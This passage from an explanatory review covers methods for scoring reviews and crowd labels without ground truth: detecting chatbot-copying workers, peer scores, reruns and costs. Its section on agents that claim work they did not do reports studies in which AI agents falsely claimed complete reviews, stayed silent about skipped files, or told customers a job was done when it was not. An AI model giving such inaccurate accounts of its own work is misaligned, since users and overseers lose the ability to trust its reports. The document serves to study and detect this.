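Outside staged tests, an editor or employer may have only the workers' outputs, and the peers may have shirked too. If several of them used the same chatbot, their outputs will agree for that reason alone.

### Crowd workers who use the same chatbot

Researchers and companies pay people on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to label data. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model on a summarization task. They try to detect such workers on multiple-choice labeling tasks, where there is no prose to inspect for signs of AI writing.

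The starting point is an older peer score called correlated agreement. In its simplest form, a worker gains a point when her label matches a peer's label on the same question, and loses a point when it matches the peer's label on a different question. Subtracting this point removes any reward for always giving the most common answer. The score still rewards workers who paste from the same chatbot, because their labels match far more often on the same question than on different ones.

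To make the correction, whoever posted the task has a language model label the questions too, and compares workers' answers only among questions that the model labeled the same way. If the model labels a set of comments "not toxic", a worker who copied its labels answers "not toxic" every time. She therefore matches a peer on the same comment exactly as often as on a different one, and scores zero. An honest worker labels some of these comments "toxic", and scores above zero if her peers label the same ones "toxic". GEM-S makes the same correction, using the abstract instead of the model's labels.

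In practice a chatbot gives different answers on different runs, so some agreement between the cheaters remains. Zhang and colleagues prove two results about how much of it the score can tolerate:

- Against every kind of cheating, the model's labels must remove nearly all the remaining correlation among the cheaters' labels, and between those labels and the truth. Real model labels generally failed this condition.
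- Against workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest, a weaker condition is enough. After the correction, two humans must share more information with each other than a chatbot shares with a human or with another chatbot. This nearly always held when the correction used the same model as the cheaters.

The weaker condition failed in one case, where GPT-4 compared pairs of AI answers. Two runs of GPT-4 still shared 0.256 after the correction, compared with 0.225 for two humans.

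The tests use real labels but simulated cheaters. In one dataset, five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, workers chose the better of two AI answers to 10,461 prompts. Zhang and colleagues replaced up to 20 percent of the workers with each of three kinds of cheater: those who submitted a language model's answers, those who answered at random, and those who nearly always gave the most common label. The table gives the average AUC for separating cheaters from the original workers when the language model was GPT-4. The error-rate model is a standard method that estimates the true answers and each worker's reliability together.

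| Labelling task | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Error-rate model | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Better answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

With cheaters who use GPT-4, the correction makes a large difference only on the task of choosing the better answer. In the worst tenth of trials on that task, the uncorrected score had an AUC of 0.43 or less, so it tended to rank cheaters above honest workers. The corrected score had an AUC of 0.77 or less in its worst tenth.

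Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with four other models. Over all 20 combinations of model and task, the correction raised the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.87, and it helped in 19 of them. But when the cheaters used GPT-3.5 to choose the better answer, the error-rate model did better than the corrected score, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.91.

Someone who doesn't know which chatbot the cheaters used can compute the score with each likely one and keep the lowest. Cheaters who use different chatbots are less of a problem, because their answers agree less and ordinary methods can detect them.

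These results depend on most peers being honest, since chatbot users never exceeded a fifth of the crowd. They also depend on people noticing things the chatbot misses. In the one-word example from the section on proofs, two honest reviewers shared 0.18. If a chatbot always gave the right verdict and the reviewers' mistakes were independent, conditioning on the chatbot's verdict would reduce that to 0, and honest reviewers would score no better than copiers. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict the method to tasks where human judgment is still the standard. The five models they tested are now old, and the gap may be smaller with current ones.

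The proofs and the main results cover only multiple-choice labels, but Zhang and colleagues also tried a rough version on reviews of 500 ICLR 2024 papers. They used GPT-4 to turn each review into 19 numbers for whether it praised, criticized or ignored aspects such as novelty and clarity. They then removed the part of each review's numbers that pointed in the same direction as an AI review of the same paper, and measured how similar the remainders were. This caught simulated cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly, though the proofs don't apply to it. A closer equivalent for free text might be GEM-S with a chatbot's review as the synopsis.

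### When the references come from a chatbot

Xu and colleagues also used a synopsis to discount borrowed content when they ranked 20 AI models as reviewers. They scored each model's reviews of ICLR 2023 papers against human reviews. Several large models beat the average human until the synopsis included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors state. The table shows how much four models' scores fell.

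| Reviewer | GEM | GEM-S with the abstract | GEM-S with stated strengths and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.8 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 7.2 | 1.9 |

Claude 3 Opus had the highest score in every column, but it lost more than three quarters of its score between the first column and the last. Much of what its reviews shared with human reviews was therefore available from the authors' own account of the paper. The choice of synopsis also changes the ranking. DeepSeek-R1, a model designed to reason at length, scores below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo on GEM but above it on both versions of GEM-S. An editor who used plain GEM to rank reviewers by thoroughness could easily put some of them in the wrong order.

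All of this relies on references that people wrote. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reference came from GPT-4o, their method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score. Rewriting the reviews removes a shared style but not shared judgments, so it wouldn't prevent this.

This can happen even when only some of the references come from a chatbot. Suppose the evaluator scores each review by how much more often its verdict matches a reference on the same paper than on a different paper. In the earlier example of reviewers who copy a worthless cue, this score was 0.5 between two copiers, 0.18 between two honest reviewers, and zero between a copier and an honest reviewer. A copier therefore outscores an honest reviewer, on average, once more than about 26 percent of the references are copies. Real chatbot reviews contain some information about the paper, so the true threshold will differ,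 but copiers could still outscore honest reviewers when well under half of the references are copies.

An evaluator can't detect this from the scores, because careful reviewers would also produce high agreement. One safeguard is to include some references from people known to have done the work, though that gives up part of the method's main advantage.

### The reviewer who is right alone

A careful reviewer can also score badly when all her peers are honest. Suppose another reviewer of the paper on symmetric functions spends two days on the main proof and discovers that its third step, which nobody else has checked, is wrong. Her review only names the topic and explains the error.

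The peer's review in the earlier example described the topic, criticized the lack of novelty, raised a doubt about harder problems and praised the clear writing. Her review, which found the error, supports only the first of these four claims, so its statement-level score is 0.25, the same as the abstract-only review's. If she had also made the usual points, she would have scored as well as the careful reviewer, but finding the error would have added nothing to her score.

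GEM might even penalize the discovery. Suppose the predicting model initially gives a 30 percent chance that the peer will criticize the proof, and raises it to 60 percent after reading her review. If the peer does criticize the proof, she gains 1 bit. If the peer doesn't, she loses about 0.8 bits, because her review lowered the predicted probability of that outcome from 70 to 40 percent. A well-calibrated model would raise its estimate less, because few reviewers catch such errors. That would reduce her loss, but also her gain when a peer agreed with her.

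This is consistent with the theory, since nobody shares her discovery. More peers would help only a little. If one reviewer in ten would catch the error, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of three peers would catch it. GEM averages over the peers, so one match out of three would earn her only a third of the credit.

The problem is smaller in crowd labelling. The workers who labelled comments answered 73 questions on average, so a few correct but unpopular labels make little difference to a worker's total. A journal referee may have written only one report, with no others to offset a low score for a correct but unpopular judgement.

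A source-informed judge can give her credit if the error is visible in the paper and her review says where to look. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They planted defects in collections of files and checked that a model could find each defect when it saw only the relevant files. The model found them all, and it stopped reporting a defect once the researchers removed it. Agents that had to review a whole collection missed about a third of the defects, even when they had opened every file. A judge that only has to check the third step of a proof should therefore have an easier job than a reviewer who has to find the mistake.

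The judge's prompt would have to include that check, which the 2024 rubric didn't. Access to the paper alone also wouldn't let the judge confirm a discovery that depends on something outside it, such as a textbook exercise that already contains the main result.

### Scoring a worker without peers

Sometimes an AI system is the only worker on a task. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, proposes running that worker again instead of finding a peer. The procedure needs a critic, a rule that sorts outputs into types. Two outputs match if they have the same type.

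1. Run the worker on the task and record the type of its output.
2. Run it again on the same task until an output of that type appears, and count the runs. Call this number n.
3. Run it on newly drawn tasks until an output of that type appears, and count the runs again. Call this number m.
4. The score is H(m − 1) − H(n − 1), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

If a match takes 2 runs on the same task and 5 runs on other tasks, the score is H(4) − H(1), which is about 1.08 nats. A worker who writes the same generic praise for every paper always matches on the first run, so both counts are 1 and the score is 0.

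Robertson proves that the average score equals the Shannon information between the task and the type of output. This can be more than the information two peers share, because a second worker's mistakes no longer reduce the score. In the one-word example, a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time shares 0.096 bits with an equally accurate peer but 0.278 bits with the truth.

Reruns could also help a reviewer who is the only one to spot an error. If an AI reviewer finds the error in the third step every time, and few other papers prompt that type of complaint, it gets credit even if no one else notices the error. But an AI reviewer that misreads the same equation every time gets the same credit.

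The method is also poorly suited to catching shirked work unless the critic is well chosen. An AI system that paraphrases abstracts will produce similar reviews of the same paper and different reviews of different papers. If the critic sorts reviews by topic, these reviews will score very well because they match readily on the same paper and rarely across papers. To catch this, the critic would have to ignore everything the abstract reveals. Robertson's proof shows that a worker can't gain on average by distorting what it found, but the proof's model doesn't include the effort of finding it.

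There is no limit on how many runs one score may need, but the average is at most 1 + 2k runs for k types of output, which is 5 runs for two types and 201 for a hundred. If the first output has a type that appears on only 1 percent of tasks, step 3 takes 100 runs on average and has about a 5 percent chance of taking more than 300. If the critic required identical wording, the wait would be impractically long for full-page reviews.

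The proof also requires the runs to be independent, with no memory of earlier attempts. Software can meet that condition, but a human referee who reads the same paper twice will remember the first reading. Robertson reports no experiments testing the proposal.

### AI agents that claim work they did not do

AI agents now do long tasks by themselves, and their users often see only a final report. Smyth and colleagues tested whether these reports are accurate. They gave 12 models five kinds of file review, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and recorded every file the agents opened. All the files fitted within each model's working memory, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space. Agents got credit for a file if they saw even one line of it that appeared nowhere else in the collection.

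Even with this lenient rule, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they told the user and how many planted defects they missed.

| Outcome | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 13.3% | 76.8% |

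About four in five incomplete reviews misled the user, either with a false claim or by staying silent. This happened with every model, including recent ones, at rates ranging from 59 percent of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

These rates don't apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to require thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The last column of the table also mixes easy and hard tasks. Agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to notice. This partly explains the 76.8 percent. Still, a method that scored only the reported defects could easily rank agents that admitted a gap below agents that hid one.

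Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and others of 20,574 coding sessions from ordinary use. In 22.58 percent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour in those sessions, the agent reported inaccurately on its own work.

In the file-review study, the researchers gave the judge the list of unopened files, so the study does not show how well a language model would notice such claims unaided. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tests this more directly. Its main dataset contains 9,876 conversations in which AI agents handled customer-service requests, such as changing a flight. A program checked whether the database ended up in the right state. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent ended by telling the customer that it had done the job. Some of these are probably honest errors, since a run also fails if the agent changes the wrong thing.

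Five judges tried to separate these false successes from real ones. The best result was an AUC of 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving it the full specification of the correct outcome didn't help (0.63). The judges tended to rate failures that the agent had admitted as worse than false successes, with AUCs between 0.18 and 0.30. Confident closing language seems to have raised their ratings of false successes, even though most versions of the test gave them the agent's tool outputs. All five judges are older than the newest agents in the file-review study, and current models might do better.

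Advani recommends a simple classifier based on which words and phrases appear in the conversation. Its AUC was about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but only 0.67 to 0.69 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The headline claim that it catches four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge is unreliable, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the classifier's test cases but nearly half of the judge's. With a tenth of cases flagged, even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes in its test set, while the classifier could have caught all of those in its own. The gap between the classifier's AUC of 0.83 and the judge's 0.64 is better evidence, since AUC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

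Neither study tests an elicitation score. On the customer-service tasks, a score that compared only closing messages would probably fail, because an agent that never issued a refund can still write "your refund is on its way" and match a peer that did issue it. File reviews provide more evidence for the score, since an agent that skips a file usually can't report what is wrong in it. Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported 83 percent of the defects whose evidence they had read, and 2 percent of the others.

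But at the rates in that study, a randomly chosen peer agent would also have left something unopened about two thirds of the time. If both agents skipped the same file, neither report would mention its defects, and comparing the reports would not reveal the omission.

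## What each method costs to run

The language model is usually the smallest expense in any of these methods. Getting an extra peer output for comparison can cost as much as the work being checked, and mistakes can cost more than the model or the extra output.

### An illustrative bill

Suppose a workshop receives 25 papers of 10,000 tokens each, and every paper gets four reviews of 1,000 tokens. That makes 100 reviews, each with three peers. For TVD-MI and the statement-level score, the organizers also compare each review with three reviews of other papers. Each review contains ten claims of about 50 tokens, and GEM's rewriting step shortens it to 200 tokens. The table leaves out the prompts' instructions and the model's replies.

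| Method | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Source-informed judge | 100 | 1.1 million |
| TVD-MI | 600 | 1.2 million |
| Statement-level score, one claim per call | 6,000 | 6.3 million |
| Statement-level score, ten claims per call | 600 | 0.9 million |
| GEM | 500 | 0.24 million |

The statement-level score uses many tokens when each call covers one claim, because the model then processes the same review 60 times. Extracting the claims adds just 100 calls and 0.1 million tokens, because each review is split only once.

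Putting all ten claims from a reference into one call cuts the total to less than the judge's. Putting all 60 claims for a review into one call would cut it to 0.4 million. But the model's answer about one claim could then influence its answer about the next, which would undo some of the benefit of splitting. Organizers who batch claims should check on a sample whether this changes the answers.

If the order of the two reviews doesn't affect the answer, TVD-MI can count one comparison towards both reviews' scores, which halves the number of calls in the table to 300.

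Only the judge reads the source, so only its token count grows with the source's length. With these reviews, the judge reads fewer tokens than TVD-MI when the source is shorter than 11,000 tokens. With a source of 100,000 tokens, the judge would read 10.1 million tokens and TVD-MI would still read 1.2 million.

The length of the model's replies can also change the comparison. If the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning in every call, that adds 20,000 tokens for the judge and 1.2 million for the statement-level score with single claims. Providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads.

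The user chooses how many comparisons to run. With the one matched and four mismatched references that Xu and colleagues used in 2026, TVD-MI would need 500 calls here. They suggest reducing noise by repeating calls, splitting references into claims several times, or using more unrelated references, all of which increase the cost.

### A reported cost that does not add up

Robertson and Koyejo report that their evaluation took 4.35 million calls and about 500 million tokens, and that the total cost "did not exceed 1.5$ for original design". That would be about 0.3 cents per million tokens, but OpenAI's list price for GPT-4o-mini was 15 cents per million input tokens. At that price, 500 million tokens would have cost about $75, before any charge for output.

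The $1.50 may cover only the original plan, which had three datasets instead of ten. But even 100 items from each dataset would need 261,000 comparisons. At the list price, $1.50 buys 10 million tokens, or about 38 per comparison, which is too few for the instructions alone.

The other totals also look doubtful. They work out to about 115 tokens per call, but each call contained instructions and two outputs, which could be up to 150 tokens each for summaries and 2,000 each for reviews. The results cover 2,254 items. At 870 comparisons per item, each method would make 1.96 million calls, not 4.35 million.

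The $1.50 figure is therefore not a sound basis for a budget, but the methods are still cheap. At 15 cents per million tokens, the workshop would pay about 17 cents for the judge, 18 cents for TVD-MI and 95 cents for the statement-level score with single claims. With a model that cost 20 times as much, the statement-level score would cost about $19, or 19 cents per review.

### Access to the model and the source

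GEM and the token version of GPPM need the probabilities a model assigns to the peer's text, and Robertson and Koyejo note that providers support such features inconsistently. A service that returns probabilities only for words its own model writes isn't enough.

An evaluator can avoid this by running an open model. According to Xu and colleagues (2024), the 8-billion-parameter Llama fits on one Nvidia L4, a relatively modest data-centre graphics processor. They rented two much more powerful H100s for the 70-billion-parameter version. All the local computation in the 2026 study took about six hours on one processor, at roughly half a second per item. At that speed, the 400 probability calculations in the workshop example would take a little over three minutes.

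Running GEM entirely on open models may make it less accurate, because its scores agreed less with human grades when an open model did the rewriting.

Judges, TVD-MI and the statement-level score need only text replies, so they work with nearly any provider, including those with the strongest models. But a source-informed judge must also see the source. A journal might refuse to send unpublished manuscripts to an outside company but still send the reviews for TVD-MI, although the reviews also reveal a good deal about the papers.

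### Smaller evaluators

GEM's rankings of AI reviewers with the small and large Llama models have a correlation of 0.93. For GEM-S, the correlation is 0.92 with the abstract and 0.90 with the longer synopsis. This is good evidence that a small model is enough to rank reviewers over many papers.

The correlations are weaker evidence for scoring one review, because they compare 20 reviewers' average scores. Even the order of those averages can change with the size of the model. DeepSeek-R1 ranks 10th on GEM with the smaller Llama and 15th with the larger one, while GPT-3.5 Turbo moves from 14th to 9th, so an editor choosing between those two reviewers would get opposite answers.

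TVD-MI also seems to give similar results when the model changes. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, compared GPT-4o-mini with a 70-billion-parameter Llama on summaries of 100 medical papers. Their rankings of 30 simulated workers had a correlation of 0.872. The correlation was lower (0.687) for which papers were harder to score.

A cheap judge can look nearly as good as an expensive one as long as nobody tries to fool it. The table compares how well the cheapest judge in the 2026 study and the best judge on each of three datasets correlate with human grades.

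| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Student reviews, several classes | 0.492 | 0.539 |
| Student reviews, one class | 0.528 | 0.631 |
| SummEval | 0.452 | 0.477 |

On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than Claude Haiku 4.5 and about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it failed far more of the manipulation and degradation tests than Sonnet did. An evaluator who chose a judge by its agreement with human grades would hardly notice this difference.

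GEM failed fewer of the manipulation tests than any judge, even with an 8-billion-parameter predictor. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did the rewriting, so this doesn't show that a small model can handle every step. Xu and colleagues didn't run these tests with a larger predictor, so the effect of the predictor's size on GEM's resistance to manipulation is unknown.

### Scoring only some of the work

Comparing every worker with every other becomes expensive as the group grows. Thirty workers on one task form 435 pairs, or 870 comparisons if the model compares each pair in both orders. Robertson reduces the number of comparisons by scoring only some of the outputs and estimating scores for the rest.

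The method borrows from item response theory, which testing organizations use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. It assumes that worker i's score on task j is approximately

s(i,j) = θ(i) − b(j)

where θ(i) is the worker's general ability and b(j) is the task's difficulty. The available scores provide estimates of both, and subtracting one from the other fills each gap.

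To test this, Robertson held back 20 percent of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The table compares predictions from all the remaining scores with predictions from about a third of the full set. The errors are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. The AUC measures how well a worker's average score separates faithful workers from lazy and deceptive ones.

| Dataset | Error with all remaining scores | Error with a third | Correlation between the two rankings | AUC with a third |
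|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.972 | 0.967 |
| Opus Books | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.983 | 0.938 |
| ICLR reviews | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.950 | 0.646 |

The scores run from −1 to 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.31, so an error of 0.117 is moderate. Using fewer scores barely increases the error. On PubMed, the AUC falls only from 0.983 to 0.967. The missing scores probably explain little of the low AUC on conference reviews, since TVD-MI separates those workers poorly anyway.

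Robertson overstates the saving by describing it as threefold. The fuller comparison used 80 percent of the scores, so the measured reduction was about 2.4-fold. Each score is also an average over comparisons with all the other workers. If one comparison can count towards both workers' scores, scoring a random third of the outputs still requires about 56 percent of the comparisons, because most pairs that include a scored worker also include an unscored one.

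A more serious problem for catching shirked work is that the formula predicts each worker's usual performance. If someone does 19 tasks carefully and shirks the twentieth, the twentieth will still get a good estimated score unless somebody scores it directly. The method can therefore save money when an employer wants to rank regular workers, but it can't show that an individual report was done carefully.

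Peer scoring also needs enough overlap between workers and tasks. In these tests, every worker had at least three scored tasks and every task had at least three scored workers. Robertson found this minimum difficult to maintain below 15 percent coverage. The workshop has only four reviews per paper, so few can be left out.

### The price of another report

Conferences already have several people review each paper, so peer references add no cost. A company that normally assigns each report to one person would have to pay for a second report on the same subject.

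Suppose a company buys 100 reports at $50 each. One peer reference per report would cost $5,000, and three per report would cost $15,000. Running the model would cost less than $20, even with the most expensive option above. A source-informed judge avoids the cost of references.

The company could duplicate a random tenth of the reports for $500. But if ten of the original 100 were shirked, the sample would include only one of them on average.

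Having an AI system write the second report would cost much less, but workers could then match it by using the same system instead of doing the work. If the original worker is an AI system, rerunning it is another cheap way to get a second report.

Duplication is worth the cost only if shirked reports do enough damage. Even if the comparison caught all ten, the company would spend $500 per shirked report found, ten times what it paid for the report. The second reports might offset part of this cost if they were also useful in other ways, such as for checking honest errors.

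### The price of a mistake

No method catches every shirker, and a method can also flag honest work. The highest AUC that Robertson and Koyejo report for TVD-MI is 0.77, on summaries of Reddit posts. If the company's scores were that accurate and followed bell curves, a cutoff that flagged the lowest-scoring 5 percent of honest reports would catch about 27 percent of the shirked ones.

With 10 shirked reports and 90 honest ones, that means about 2.7 correct accusations and 4.5 false ones. Duplicating every report would cost over $1,800 per shirked report found. This calculation favors TVD-MI, because a low score for a pair doesn't show which of the two workers was at fault.

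Accusing everyone it flagged would benefit the company overall only if a false accusation did less than about 0.6 times as much harm as an undetected shirked report. That seems unlikely when an accusation can make someone lose their income or reputation. Robertson and Koyejo advise using TVD-MI alongside other judgment rather than as a standalone ranking.

Fines would also fall on honest workers. Suppose shirking saves a worker $40 of effort but raises the risk of a fine from 5 percent to 27 percent. The fine would have to be about $180 to deter shirking. An honest worker would then lose an average of $9 per report, and would presumably want higher pay to make up for it.

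The same calculation gives a fine of about $2,200 at the AUC of 0.544 that TVD-MI achieved on conference reviews. Honest workers would lose an average of $110 on each $50 report, so they would have good reason to turn the job down.

False accusations may also fall repeatedly on the same people, such as workers who notice things their peers don't or, with a judge that gives polished writing higher scores, careful workers writing in a second language. Averaging over more reports won't remove errors that recur for the same worker.

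Having a person check the flagged reports first would avoid many false accusations, but it adds to the expense. If each check costs $20, the company would spend about $145 to confirm fewer than three shirkers, whom it had paid about $137 in total. The checks would therefore be worth paying for only if shirked reports cost the company more than it paid for them, or if checking discouraged other workers from shirking.
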